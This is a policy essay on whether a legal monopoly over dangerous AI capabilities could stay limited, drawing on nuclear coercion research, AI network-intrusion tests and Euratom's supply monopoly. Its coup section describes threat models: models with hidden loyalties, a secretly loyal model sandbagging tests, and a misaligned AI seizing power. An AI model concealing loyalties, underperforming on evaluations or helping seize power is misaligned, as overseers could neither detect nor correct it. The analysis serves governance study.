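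### Horsepox and the control of samples

A line can also fail because people no longer need the thing it restricts. For decades, governments kept smallpox away from would-be attackers mainly by confining the known samples to two laboratories. In 2017 news came out that David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta had made horsepox, a related virus that scientists believed extinct in nature. Without a sample, they worked from its published genetic sequence and bought the DNA from a commercial supplier for about $100,000. They wanted to develop a better vaccine, and horsepox isn't a threat to people, but critics worried that others could make smallpox in much the same way.

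Locking up the samples still prevents theft and accidents, but it is no longer enough, so attention moved to the companies that sell DNA. Many of them were already checking customers and orders voluntarily. The new controls affected a whole industry, and most of its customers had nothing to do with smallpox.

The same could happen with model weights. A sole holder might guard its copy perfectly, but this would protect much less if another developer could train an equivalent model two years later for a hundredth of the original cost. The authority would then want control over chips, data or research methods, which its original mandate did not cover.

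### Whether the mandate has to cover the whole frontier

A monopoly defined by a compute threshold would almost certainly extend beyond the most dangerous capabilities. The threshold would cover frontier models from the first day and, as it falls, more and more smaller ones. A line based on perplexity would be just as broad. Lines based on purpose or use can stay narrow for much longer, but only because they leave general models, including those that can hack, in private hands. That suits someone who mostly fears criminals, but not someone who fears theft or loss of control.

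A test for one dangerous ability falls in between, and the result depends on the ability. For biology, developers may be able to stay outside the monopoly by filtering their training data. For hacking, a fair test would probably have put every frontier model in 2026 under the monopoly, and cheaper training would bring more developers over the line each year even if nobody changed the mandate.

A compute threshold could still be used to determine which developers have to take the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lowering the threshold from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ FLOP raises the number of developers it covers from 5 to 60, and that 10 of the 60 have models that fail the test for a dangerous ability. All 60 would lose their models if compute alone defined the monopoly, but if the threshold only triggered the test, 10 would lose their models and the other 50 would lose some time and money. Drift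 in the threshold would then mostly lead to more testing rather than a larger monopoly, at least for abilities that developers can leave out of their models.

A capability test can also let the mandate shrink. A model that can break into a typical hospital network is dangerous because of how those networks are defended now, and their defences can improve. If the law based the line on the defences hospitals and banks actually have, instead of a fixed score, evaluators could return models to the market as those defences improved. The test network would need regular updates, and someone other than the monopoly holder should make them, because the holder would lose part of its monopoly each time the defences got better.

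## Whether exclusive control of the most dangerous capabilities gives power over everything else

A mandate can give its sole holder broad power even if it stays as narrow as legislators wrote it. A body that controls only codebreaking AI might be able to read the private messages of ministers, judges and company directors, and so influence decisions that have nothing to do with encryption. If one capability gives that much power, careful drafting won't prevent the concentration of power that critics fear.

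### Four routes to broader power

A sole holder could turn its capability into general power in four ways.

- *Threats*: the holder demands something and threatens to use the capability against anyone who refuses.
- *Withholding*: the holder stops serving people who depend on it. A body that scans hospital software might suspend the scans for a country that taxed the wrong companies.
- *Friends first*: the holder protects its allies before everyone else. Attackers can study a software repair to find the flaw it fixes, so an ally's early repair can make everyone still waiting less safe than before.
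- *Further capabilities*: the holder uses the capability to gain others outside its mandate, for example by stealing a rival's weights or designing better AI.

A duty to provide access addresses withholding and, if it also fixes the order of service, favouritism. It does little about threats or further capabilities. The capabilities on the usual lists also differ in which routes to power they open. The ratings below are rough judgements.

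| Capability | Threats | Withholding | Friends first | Further capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Strong | Strong until users find a substitute | Strong | Moderate, through theft and sabotage |
| Codebreaking | Moderate, since reading messages secretly is often worth more | Moderate | Strong, through early warning of broken ciphers | Moderate, through stolen secrets |
| Biological design | Moderate, since a pathogen could spread back to the holder | Strong if vaccines depend on it | Strong | Weak |
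| Automated AI research | Weak at first | Moderate | Moderate | Very strong |

### What nuclear threats have achieved

The best evidence on threats comes from nuclear weapons. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book on nuclear coercion, covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. Because some demands came from several states at once, there are 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force.

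Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, and those without them 32 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the closest match to a sole holder, it succeeded 16 percent of the time, against 33 percent in all other cases. After adjusting for the military balance, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. The United States could not frighten Iran into releasing the hostages taken at the US embassy in 1979.

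The sample is small. If the pairs were independent, the raw figures would be compatible with anything from nuclear weapons lowering the success rate by about 25 percentage points to raising it by about 1. The pairs aren't fully independent, because three of the ten nuclear successes were a single threat that three countries made jointly against Serb forces around Sarajevo (Perkovich 2017, *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*). Even so, a large advantage from nuclear weapons should have shown up.

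Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51 percent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, where targets usually resist most, compared with 72 percent for other challengers. This suggests that nuclear states were not picking harder fights, which could have hidden an advantage. A separate analysis of 348 territorial disputes, which Perkovich summarises, found that nuclear states won concessions 35 percent of the time and other states 36 percent.

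The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he studied crises between nuclear-armed states and argued that the side with more nuclear weapons can run greater risks because it expects to lose less in a nuclear war. His data cover 52 pairs of states. According to *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, the side with more weapons was more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

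Each side thinks the other used bad data. Kroenig objected that some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's early results implied that weaker states are better at coercion, which he found absurd. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85 percent of the cases in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for instance, American planes carried Belgian troops to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union complained. The database records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither had threatened the other. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that having weapons that could survive an attack mattered more than having more weapons. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from so small a sample.

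Kroenig's result is in any case less relevant to a monopoly, because both sides in his crises had nuclear weapons. A study by Beardsley and Asal challenges the sceptics more directly, since it found that states with a nuclear monopoly over their opponent were more likely to prevail. However, it used the same disputed database.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, criticise both camps for counting crises in which nuclear weapons played no part. They found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state threatened to use nuclear weapons unless another state changed its behaviour, and they judge three of them plausible successes. They also distinguish threats the target could foresee from threats that surprised it. A state that expects a nuclear threat and stays in the dispute anyway is probably determined, so the size of the arsenals doesn't predict who will give way. A surprised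 state hasn't made that choice, so a large imbalance in arsenals is more likely to make it concede. Their clearest example is Japan in 1945.

The evidence therefore counts against the idea that a state can dictate to everyone else because it alone has a terrible weapon. It does not settle whether threats work when the capability is new and the target did not expect it, as might happen with AI.

### A weapon that works in secret and by degrees

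Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons why nuclear threats fail. Nuclear weapons can destroy a disputed city but can't capture it, using them would bring a fierce international reaction, and the challenger's stakes are rarely high enough to justify provoking that reaction. All three reasons apply less to an AI that breaks into networks. It can copy documents, move money or shut down a single port for an afternoon. Its holder may be able to deny responsibility, and a minor attack could be worth the reaction it provokes even in a minor dispute.

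A less destructive weapon can be better for coercion if its holder is more likely to use it. A target should give in to a threat if q × D > V, where q is the chance that the holder carries out the threat, D is the damage if it does, and V is what giving in would cost the target. Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving in would cost a government $1 billion. If a nuclear attack would do $1 trillion of damage but the government sees only a 1 in 2,000 chance of one, its expected loss is $500 million and it should refuse. If a cyberattack would do $5 billion of damage and the government sees a 40 percent chance of one, its expected loss is $2 billion and it should give in.

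But secrecy also makes threats harder. The target has to know who is making the demand, so the holder gives up most of its deniability. To be believed, the holder may have to demonstrate an attack, and the target can then repair the flaw it exploited, disconnect machines or improve its backups. If these defenses cut the possible damage from $5 billion to $2 billion, the expected loss would fall to $800 million and the government should refuse the demand.

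The holder may not need to threaten anyone. If it can read another government's instructions to its negotiators, it knows how much that government is willing to concede. A count of threats would not include such a case, so we can't use the record of nuclear threats to estimate how much power covert access would give.

### Breaking into a simulated company network

The AI Security Institute's tests give some idea of how cheaply a holder could use this capability. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Constantin reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier test networks.

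| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Attacking 10,000 such networks at $168 each would cost about $1.7 million. Real attacks would often fail. The simulated network had no security team watching it, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even if defenders stopped 95 percent of the attacks, the holder would get into 500 networks. This estimate is crude because defenders who spotted one attack would warn others.

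The results also show that GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, while GPT-6 Astra, a later model from the same company, always did. A sole holder whose models were only slightly better at programming than everyone else's might therefore have an ability that nobody else had. It would also be the only party able to test its own defences against such a model.

The tests measured whether a model could take control of one network, not whether a government would change its policy to keep a model out, so they provide little evidence of what a holder could gain politically. Because the AI Security Institute published the results at once, governments can now expect such attacks and prepare for them. A sole holder that kept its test results secret would preserve the surprise that, according to Downes and Glaser, makes threats more effective.

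### Who had leverage over access in 2026

Withholding and favouring friends are easier to study, because companies and governments spent much of 2026 arguing over who could use restricted hacking models.

| Dispute | Who had leverage | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos | The White House, informally | At most a short delay, since Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June |
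| The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department, through export law | Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone and agreed to extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations |
| Germany's central bank wanted access for European banks | Anthropic and the US government | A public complaint, while OpenAI offered Europe its own help with cyber defence |

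In these disputes the American government had the strongest position. It could stop the supply by law, and Londoño argues that its power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. Anthropic could choose its customers only while officials allowed it to. European institutions could ask, complain or go to a competitor. A Commerce Department order achieved much more than a White House objection, which suggests that legal power mattered more than political pressure.

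No public evidence shows the American government trading access to the models for an unrelated concession, such as a vote at the United Nations or a trade deal. It used its leverage to control the models themselves. Foreign users still suffered from decisions they had no say in, and they were the last to regain access when one of the models became available again.

The leverage gained by withholding a capability depends on how long people would have to go without it. If losing access would cost a country's banks $50 million a month and they could get a substitute in eight months, they would lose about $400 million. Competition kept that period short in 2026, because OpenAI soon had a comparable model and open-weight models were less than a year behind. A legal monopoly would prohibit substitutes, and if the banks had to go without one for five years, they would lose $3 billion. So a mandate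 intended to prevent misuse could greatly increase the holder's leverage even if its model never improved.

### Automated AI research

Automated AI research differs from the other capabilities because it produces more capability. A sole holder could use it to improve its own models' hacking, persuasion, military planning and everything else, including abilities not listed in the mandate.

If the holder starts level with outsiders and makes s years' worth of progress for every year of theirs, its lead after t years is (s − 1) × t years. With s = 2, the holder would be five years ahead at the end of a five-year monopoly. The lead could also come much faster. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that, once AI can do all AI research, software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four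 months. That is nine times the normal pace, and would put the holder about two years and eight months ahead of everyone else.

A mandate that gives one body the exclusive right to *use* automated AI research is therefore broad, whatever its wording. Legislators could narrow it by letting the body guard the capability but not use it to improve its own models, though this would be close to a ban. They could instead limit the body to safety research, but someone would have to distinguish that from other research, which is difficult because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. They could also require the body to share its improved general models with outsiders. That would shrink its lead but spread abilities such as hacking, which come with general skill.

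These restrictions weaken one of the best arguments for a temporary monopoly, which is that a single project could slow down and have AI do much more safety research at the critical moment. Advocates who want that benefit have to accept that the monopoly's holder may have enormous power, at least for a while.

### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

Davidson and colleagues examine what someone could do with such a lead. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to obey them, and those people can refuse. The study describes three ways that AI better than the top human experts could remove this check.

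*Singular loyalty* means that AI systems openly obey one leader. An army of robots built to follow the president's orders might follow illegal ones too. *Secret loyalty* means that the systems hide whom they obey, a danger Hadshar and Davidson had already feared from a single Western project. A company's head could have AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to later generations until some of them controlled military equipment. *Exclusive access* means that a few people have unmatched abilities in areas such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

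Only exclusive access requires no one to put AI in charge of soldiers' or officials' work beforehand, and it is also what a limited monopoly creates by law. It could develop in steps:

1. A project gets ahead, because costs rise, AI speeds up its research or a government merges its rivals.
2. It keeps its most powerful abilities private for safety reasons.
3. Inside the project, AI replaces the researchers who used to need access to the best models.
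4. Senior leaders demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, citing productivity or national security.
5. They use it to design weapons, plan a seizure of power or hide loyalties in other people's systems.

Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse. Outside auditors with weaker AI might not find a secret loyalty. If the army and the ministries buy all their AI from one supplier, a single hidden fault affects them all. Davidson and colleagues therefore think the danger is much greater with one project than with several. They want governments to avoid centralising AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

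A limited monopoly on hacking would give its holder only one of these abilities, and other companies could still use general AI to audit its systems. That makes the later steps harder but not impossible, because the study also describes hackers taking over an army's autonomous weapons, and past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. The more of its armed forces a country automates, the more dangerous a narrow monopoly on hacking becomes, even if the mandate stays the same.

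### Replies to the coup study

Davidson and colleagues raise some of the objections in their study. Since 2020 more than twenty groups have trained models among the most expensive of their time, compared with four in the previous two decades. Small companies can catch up cheaply, spies can steal weights, and larger profits attract competitors. Davidson and colleagues think these trends are weaker than those towards concentration. OpenAI's quick progress in hacking after Mythos Preview suggests that a leading company can't count on remaining the only one with a capability, though events in 2026 don't settle the matter. Advocates of a monopoly can make little use of these objections, because the objections rely on competition that the advocates' law would suppress.

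Another reply is that institutions adopt technology slowly, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe. If an army takes twenty years to automate, everyone else has time to notice. This is a good answer to the scenarios with robot soldiers, but it works less well against exclusive access, because a leader can use AI for hacking or political strategy without waiting for the army to adopt it.

A commenter in an online discussion of the study *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup could lead to an AI takeover, because the coup's leaders would have to trust their AI systems and couldn't easily use people to control them. A misaligned system could then seize power for itself. If so, the dangers of abuse and of losing control rise together, and the earlier comparison of ten holders with one understates the monopoly's risk because it treats the two dangers separately.

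The study gives no overall probability of a coup, but it argues that safeguards could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts early. These include rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of the strongest models. The study shows that exclusive access could be enough for a small group to seize power, but not that the chance is above 2 percentage points, the level at which the monopoly stops being worthwhile on the earlier numbers.

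### A company, a state or a coalition

Forethought asks which of three possible holders could become a world government if it built AGI first. A private company is the least likely to, because its own government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. The Commerce Department's order supports this. But the government's advantage also means that a company with a monopoly would in practice give much of its power to its government, with fewer rules than a public body would have. If the government failed to act, power might belong to the company's chief executive or largest shareholders.

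A state has no government above it to restrain it. Other countries could threaten war or refuse to sell it parts for making chips, but restraining a state this way is dangerous. A coalition that includes the whole chip supply chain would be even harder for outsiders to restrain, since it would have more force and fewer strong opponents. Its advantage is that if one member became authoritarian, the others could resist, provided they had real votes. In Forethought's own draft treaty, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone, so its partners would restrain it less than one might expect in a coalition.

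Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a body open to every country, partly because, in one survey, 64 percent of people across 24 countries approved of government by a strongman or by the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, criticises a similar plan by Amodei, in which democracies would share advanced chips with each other and restrict access for adversaries. Ryan objects that a pathogen or a runaway AI system would not stop at the coalition's borders, that the countries most exposed to these dangers would have no part in writing the rules, and that inspectors would have no access to the rival states where some of the risk lies.

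Ryan's objection applies directly to the friends-first route, which a coalition of this kind would make official policy. Forethought partly agrees, warning that outsiders who fear domination might steal the weights, neglect safety or attack the project. It suggests offering them large benefits and believable promises to respect their sovereignty. The holder of a monopoly on hacking alone could, for example, promise to deliver security fixes to everyone at the same time, which would be believable because outsiders could check whether the holder had kept the promise.

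### What would show that the power is containable

Researchers could test each route separately. To test threats, they could repeat the AI Security Institute's experiment on copies of real hospital and bank networks, with security teams on duty and the setup error corrected, and measure how long each organisation took to recover. If most hospitals were working normally again within a day or two, threatening them would give the holder little leverage. To test withholding, the holder could suspend its service for a month while users relied on other tools. A serious failure in the first week would show that the holder already had too much leverage, though getting through the month would not show that a country could manage for a year.

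Once a flaw had been repaired everywhere, the holder could publish the date each country received the warning, which would show any favouritism. If foreign banks regularly waited weeks longer than domestic ones, the holder would have to explain why.

Further capabilities are harder to check. Outside experts could compare the holder's general models with the best public ones every few months. A steady gap would be reassuring, but a growing one would mean the holder was gaining power outside its mandate. The comparison works only if the experts can test the holder's best models and those models perform as well as they can. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leader could tell a secretly loyal model to do badly in tests.

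The most persuasive evidence would be a real conflict that the holder lost. For example, a court might stop it from cutting off a foreign customer, or its own staff might refuse an order to attack a target outside the mandate, and the holder would have to give in even though it badly wanted not to. Something like this happened to a company in 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its models because the American government ordered it to. But there was no comparable case that year of anyone making the American government give up an advantage it wanted to keep.

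## Euratom's ownership of fissile material

In 1957 Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. The treaty gave Euratom legal title to its members' civil plutonium and enriched uranium, which can be used in nuclear weapons, and Euratom still owns them. A single agency also has the sole right to sign contracts for nuclear material. The rest of the energy industry stayed outside Euratom's control, so the arrangement is the closest legal precedent for a limited monopoly.

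### What France wanted and what Germany accepted

France demanded the monopoly. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, an account of the 1955–57 negotiations, France argued that a monopoly would give everyone access without discrimination and make it possible to control how the material was used. France also wanted Euratom to have as much influence in nuclear affairs as the United States and the Soviet Union. But its main aims, in this account, were to stop West Germany from developing an independent nuclear industry and to get enough cheap material for its own plants.

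In December 1956 France asked its partners to guarantee it preferential supplies for ten years. West Germany, which wanted to build up its own industry, was among those that objected. France replied that Euratom's ownership and monopoly were not negotiable, but offered to let countries buy elsewhere if Euratom's supplies were too small, too expensive or on different terms from those on the world market. France and West Germany kept arguing about ownership until January. In February 1957 the six governments agreed that Euratom would own only "special" fissile materials, essentially plutonium and enriched uranium, and not ores or natural uranium.

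Public ownership was originally an American idea. André Bouquet, an official at Euratom's supply agency, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 68* (2001) that US law at the time made all fissile material government property. American diplomats reportedly insisted on a similar system in Europe before they would sell Europeans enriched uranium or accept Euratom's inspectors in place of their own. The United States allowed private ownership in 1964, which removed one of the main reasons for Euratom's ownership, but the Europeans never changed their treaty.

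The monopoly had few wholehearted supporters even at the start. Bouquet writes that France's five partners accepted Euratom mainly in return for French support for the common market. Officials at France's own atomic energy commission called it "Le Raton", the little rat. Governments may well support an AI monopoly for similarly mixed reasons, such as holding back a rival's industry. Its scope would then depend on bargaining as well as on which capabilities are dangerous.

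### Who owns the fuel and who uses it

The Euratom Treaty separates owning fissile material from using it. Under Article 86, special fissile material that anyone in a member state produces or imports belongs to Euratom if it is subject to Euratom's inspections. Under Article 87, whoever lawfully possesses the material may use and consume it without limit, as long as they follow the treaty's rules on inspection, supply, health and safety. A power company, for example, can use fuel it has paid for even though Euratom legally owns it.

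Financially, the company is in much the same position as an owner. Suppose it imports enriched uranium worth €50 million. In a special account, Euratom owes the company €50 million for becoming the owner, and the company owes Euratom €50 million for keeping the material, so the two debts cancel. If the uranium's value then rises to €60 million, Article 89 gives the company the €10 million gain. The company would also bear any loss in value.

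The supply chapter of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives the Euratom Supply Agency two further powers. Its *right of option* lets it acquire material produced inside Euratom before the producers use, transfer or store it. Its *exclusive right to conclude contracts* means that no supply deal is binding without it, whether the material comes from inside or outside Euratom. Both powers cover ores and natural uranium as well as special fissile materials. The compromise of February 1957 therefore narrowed Euratom's ownership much more than its monopoly on supply.

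The founders expected the Agency to run the market by matching users' needs with producers' offers. It has to meet every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it. If users ordered 1,000 tonnes and producers could supply only 800, each user would get 80 percent of its order. Under Article 66, users may buy directly from outside Euratom for a year if the European Commission, which supervises the Agency, finds that the Agency can't deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessive prices. The Commission can extend this period. Article 66 retains two of France's three exceptions.

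Article 52 requires equal access to supplies and bans practices that give some users a privileged position. Bouquet traces the rule to France's wish for uranium from the Belgian Congo, which Belgium had promised to the United States under an exclusive contract. By the time the contract ended, the Congo was independent and uranium was plentiful. The article also forbids the Agency to discriminate based on a user's intended use of the material, unless that use is unlawful or breaks a foreign supplier's conditions. This rule was essential to the countries that wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. Although Euratom's inspectors guard against the diversion of civil material, the Agency could not refuse to supply a member simply because it was making nuclear weapons.

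### A review clause with no consequence

Nobody in 1957 could predict how the nuclear industry would develop, so the founders arranged for governments to reconsider the supply chapter. Under Article 76, the Council, where member governments vote, "may confirm these provisions in their entirety" seven years after 1 January 1958. Otherwise, new provisions "shall" replace them. The article does not cover the case where the Council neither confirms the old rules nor agrees on new ones.

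By the Commission's reading, a simple majority of four of the six governments could confirm the chapter, but replacing it required all six. Any government that liked the existing rules could therefore keep them by refusing to agree to new ones. The Commission proposed amendments on 28 November 1964, about five weeks before the seven years ran out. The Council discussed them but made no decision.

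France had warned that the legal position would become uncertain. In November 1965 the French government told French companies that the chapter no longer applied, according to *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer* (1971), which advised the Court of Justice on the case that followed. France's atomic energy commission then began to deal directly with foreign suppliers and customers. It bought 3,555 kg of slightly enriched uranium from West Germany, an unstated amount of plutonium from Canada and 116 kg of plutonium from Italy's state electricity company. It also sold about 2,000 kg of enriched uranium to Italy. International inspectors count 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so by that measure the Italian plutonium alone was enough for about 14.

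Euratom's inspectors uncovered these deals, mainly in 1968, and the Commission took France to court in 1971. In its *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971), the Court of Justice ruled that the chapter was still in force and that France had broken it. The court reasoned that the member states had created a community of unlimited duration and transferred real powers to it. Those powers could return to the states only through an express provision in the treaty, and Article 76 was not one. Article 76 was meant to let governments adapt the supply system, so the system did not lapse if they failed to adapt it. If it had lapsed, Euratom would have had no supply rules in an area where the treaty required a common policy.

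France also argued that it could not be blamed for acting on a reasonable reading of an unclear text. The Court of Justice answered that France should have used the treaty's remedy and sued the Council for failing to act. The court also held that it did not matter whether the other countries had suffered any harm. France won only on a minor complaint that it had stopped submitting annual reports on uranium prospecting.

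The text of Article 76 was less clear than the judges' confident tone suggests. *Permanence of Powers*, a commentary by Brush, a lawyer at the US Atomic Energy Commission, reports that the German and Dutch versions clearly supported the Court's reading but the French and Italian versions were less clear. Brush still thinks the decision was clearly correct. The Agency had signed many long-term contracts, and none of them provided for the Agency ceasing to exist. Brush also points out that France denied the Agency's authority but kept using supply arrangements the Agency had made with the United States.

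The judges described the old rules as being in force only "on a temporary basis" until the Council acted. The Council was supposed to settle them by 1965 but still hasn't confirmed or replaced them. The Commission's first proposals, revised in 1970, failed, as did another set from 1982, revised in 1984. *The Splendid Durability of the Provisional* (Handrlica, 2018) found that no attempt had succeeded. In the early 2000s, one plan for a European constitution would have abolished the supply and ownership chapters as obsolete, but governments did not adopt it. They kept the Euratom Treaty in force when they agreed the Lisbon Treaty in 2007, but that was not the confirmation Article 76 requires. The Euratom Supply Agency still cites the original chapter as its legal basis.

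The same six governments had given their 1951 coal and steel treaty a real end date by concluding it for fifty years. If the founders of an AI monopoly want its powers to lapse unless renewed, they would have to say so explicitly in the mandate, because after Case 7/71 it would be unwise to rely on judges to infer it. They would also have to decide what happens to the holder's contracts when the powers lapse, or the contracts will become an argument for keeping the monopoly.

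### A monopoly that mostly signs other people's contracts

France's other defence in Case 7/71 was that the Agency had always applied the chapter in a "purely formal" way. There was a good deal of truth in this. The founders had planned for a shortage of uranium, but there was soon a surplus, and the Agency never became the central buyer they had intended. Under rules it adopted in 1960, users of natural uranium could choose a supplier and negotiate the terms themselves. They then sent the contract to the Agency, which counted as having concluded it unless it objected within eight days. The United States was almost the only seller of enriched uranium and largely set the conditions.

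The Commission answered that the Agency could still object to any contract and had helped negotiate good terms with the Americans. The Court of Justice accepted that the Agency had not balanced supply and demand for special fissile materials in a way that produced a market price, but thought the Agency had helped users in every member state get equal access to American supplies. The Court also held that rules remain binding even if market conditions make them temporarily less necessary.

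Later practice supports both sides. The Agency's powers are very broad on paper, but it uses only one of them regularly.

| Power | What it allows | Use in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Euratom holds title to special fissile material | Still in force, but lawful possessors have nearly all the benefits |
| Right of option | The Agency may acquire what producers inside Euratom make | Never used independently of ordinary supply contracts |
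| Exclusive right to conclude contracts | The Agency may sign, refuse or attach conditions | Used regularly, almost always to approve terms that others have negotiated |
| Price correction | The Commission may reset prices that favour some users | Not used by 2001 |
| Stockpiles | The Agency may build commercial stocks and the Commission emergency ones | Not built by 2018 |

ENU, a Portuguese uranium company, tried to make the Agency use its right of option. It had no reactors at home to sell to and was running out of customers abroad. According to a court document on Lexploria, a legal database, ENU asked the Agency in 1987 and 1988 to take 350 tonnes. In 1993 it won a judgment that the Commission had wrongly failed to answer its request. The Commission then refused the request, and the courts upheld the refusal. They found that the treaty gives some preference to Euratom users but does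 not oblige them to buy from Euratom producers.

Handrlica repeats another lawyer's description of Euratom's ownership as "an empty shell", which seems fair for the ownership chapter alone. But Handrlica also writes that the Agency has never used its exclusive right over material from outside Euratom. This goes too far, because the Agency used that right against a German power company in 1994.

### Russian uranium for a German reactor

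In the early 1990s, very cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union reached Western markets. The Agency worried that European power companies would come to depend on it and that other producers would close. From 1992, it therefore tried to limit each user's purchases from the former Soviet republics to about a quarter of its natural uranium and a fifth of its enrichment. The Agency applied these limits contract by contract rather than through a regulation.

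Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, which ran a nuclear power station in Germany, challenged this policy. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) describes the dispute. In November 1993 the company submitted a contract to buy 400 tonnes of natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels. The price was low and the contract did not name a country of origin, so the Agency asked where the uranium came from. British Nuclear Fuels replied that it would come from the former Soviet republics, probably Russia. On 6 January 1994 the Agency signed the contract on the condition that none of the uranium came from those countries, directly or indirectly. This condition made the deal useless to Lippe-Ems, at least at the agreed price.

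Lippe-Ems objected that the Agency had no explicit authority to make diversification policy and had never announced its quotas. It also argued that Euratom could have used less restrictive means, such as building up emergency stocks or supporting prospecting. The European Commission replied that the exclusive right to sign contracts included the right to decide on what terms to sign. It said that the Agency assessed each case individually rather than applying a fixed quota, and that stocks and prospecting were mostly the responsibility of other institutions. In 1997 a court upheld the Agency's decision on three grounds: the need for diverse suppliers, prices unrelated to the market, and the unfair advantage the company would have had over other users. On appeal in 1999, the Court of Justice held that the first ground was sufficient.

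Critics of limited monopolies can learn a lot from this case because the Agency took a power that many people had expected it to use in a shortage and used it to limit cheap imports during a glut, without any change to the treaty. Companies had no formal text in which to check the limits in advance, and the courts gave the Agency broad discretion. Bouquet defends the policy, arguing that a glut can also threaten secure supplies by driving producers out of business.

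The case is weaker evidence of scope growth in the usual sense, because the Agency still controlled only nuclear material. Euratom's remit grew more clearly through its original power to protect workers and the public from radiation than through ownership or the supply monopoly. Handrlica describes how the Court of Justice interpreted that power broadly enough for Euratom to make rules on the safety of nuclear installations. Many people would think this expansion was sensible.

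The Euratom Supply Agency could become much more active again. Under its *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (2021), a supply contract is void unless the Agency signs it. The Agency normally decides within ten working days, and a company can challenge a refusal before the Commission and then in court. But if the Agency finds that regular supplies are in danger, it can suspend free negotiation and return to a centralised procedure, even after decades without using that power.

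As sole buyer, the Euratom Supply Agency can refuse a Russian contract, but its legal powers can't create new suppliers for the power stations that need the fuel. The *ESA Annual Report 2024* (2025) welcomed the Commission's May 2025 plan to end imports of Russian energy. However, Russia still delivered 2,346 tonnes of natural uranium to the EU in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. S&P Global reports that Russian enrichment deliveries rose that year from 2.45 million to 2.735 million separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment, though Russia's share of the market fell.

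### How Britain took back its plutonium

Britain joined Euratom in 1973 and left it, along with the EU's other institutions, in January 2020, although Euratom's rules continued to apply there until the end of that year. The lawyer Anna Södersten pointed out, in an article listed in the EC Library's *Euratom Treaty*, that before the 2016 referendum neither academics nor the public had discussed what would happen to Britain's membership.

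Legal title was fairly easy to transfer. Britain has the world's largest stock of civil plutonium, about 140 tonnes, and most of it had been Euratom's property. Under the Withdrawal Agreement, Euratom's ownership of special fissile material in Britain ended with the transition period, and title passed to whoever already had the right to use the material, so no plutonium had to be moved. An exception protected Euratom's supply policy. If a company in a remaining member state had the right to use material stored in Britain, the Supply Agency kept its exclusive right over contracts to supply that material to buyers in Britain or other countries outside Euratom.

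Replacing what Euratom had done for Britain took much more work. Euratom's inspectors had checked British nuclear material and kept accounts of it. Parliament passed a law in 2018 to create a national system, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation had to hire and train inspectors and set up its own accounting. Britain also signed new inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. It needed new cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia because their nuclear trade with Britain had relied on agreements with Euratom. Britain and Japan updated their existing agreement, and Britain signed one with Euratom in December 2020.

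Britain gave notice in March 2017, which left it about three years and nine months to prepare, and it already had a large nuclear industry and an experienced regulator. A smaller country would probably have found the transition harder. Similarly, a member leaving an AI monopoly might regain its legal rights immediately but lack the evaluators, secure facilities and trusted suppliers to use them safely.

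### Fuel runs out but weights can be copied

Euratom can let power companies use its fissile material without limit because the main danger is that someone diverts the fuel to a bomb, not that a company uses it in a reactor, and inspectors can look for diversion. But a company with unlimited use of the weights of a model that can break into networks already has the dangerous capability. A law that copied Articles 86 and 87 would make one body the owner of all such weights but leave companies free to run them, so it would prevent very little.

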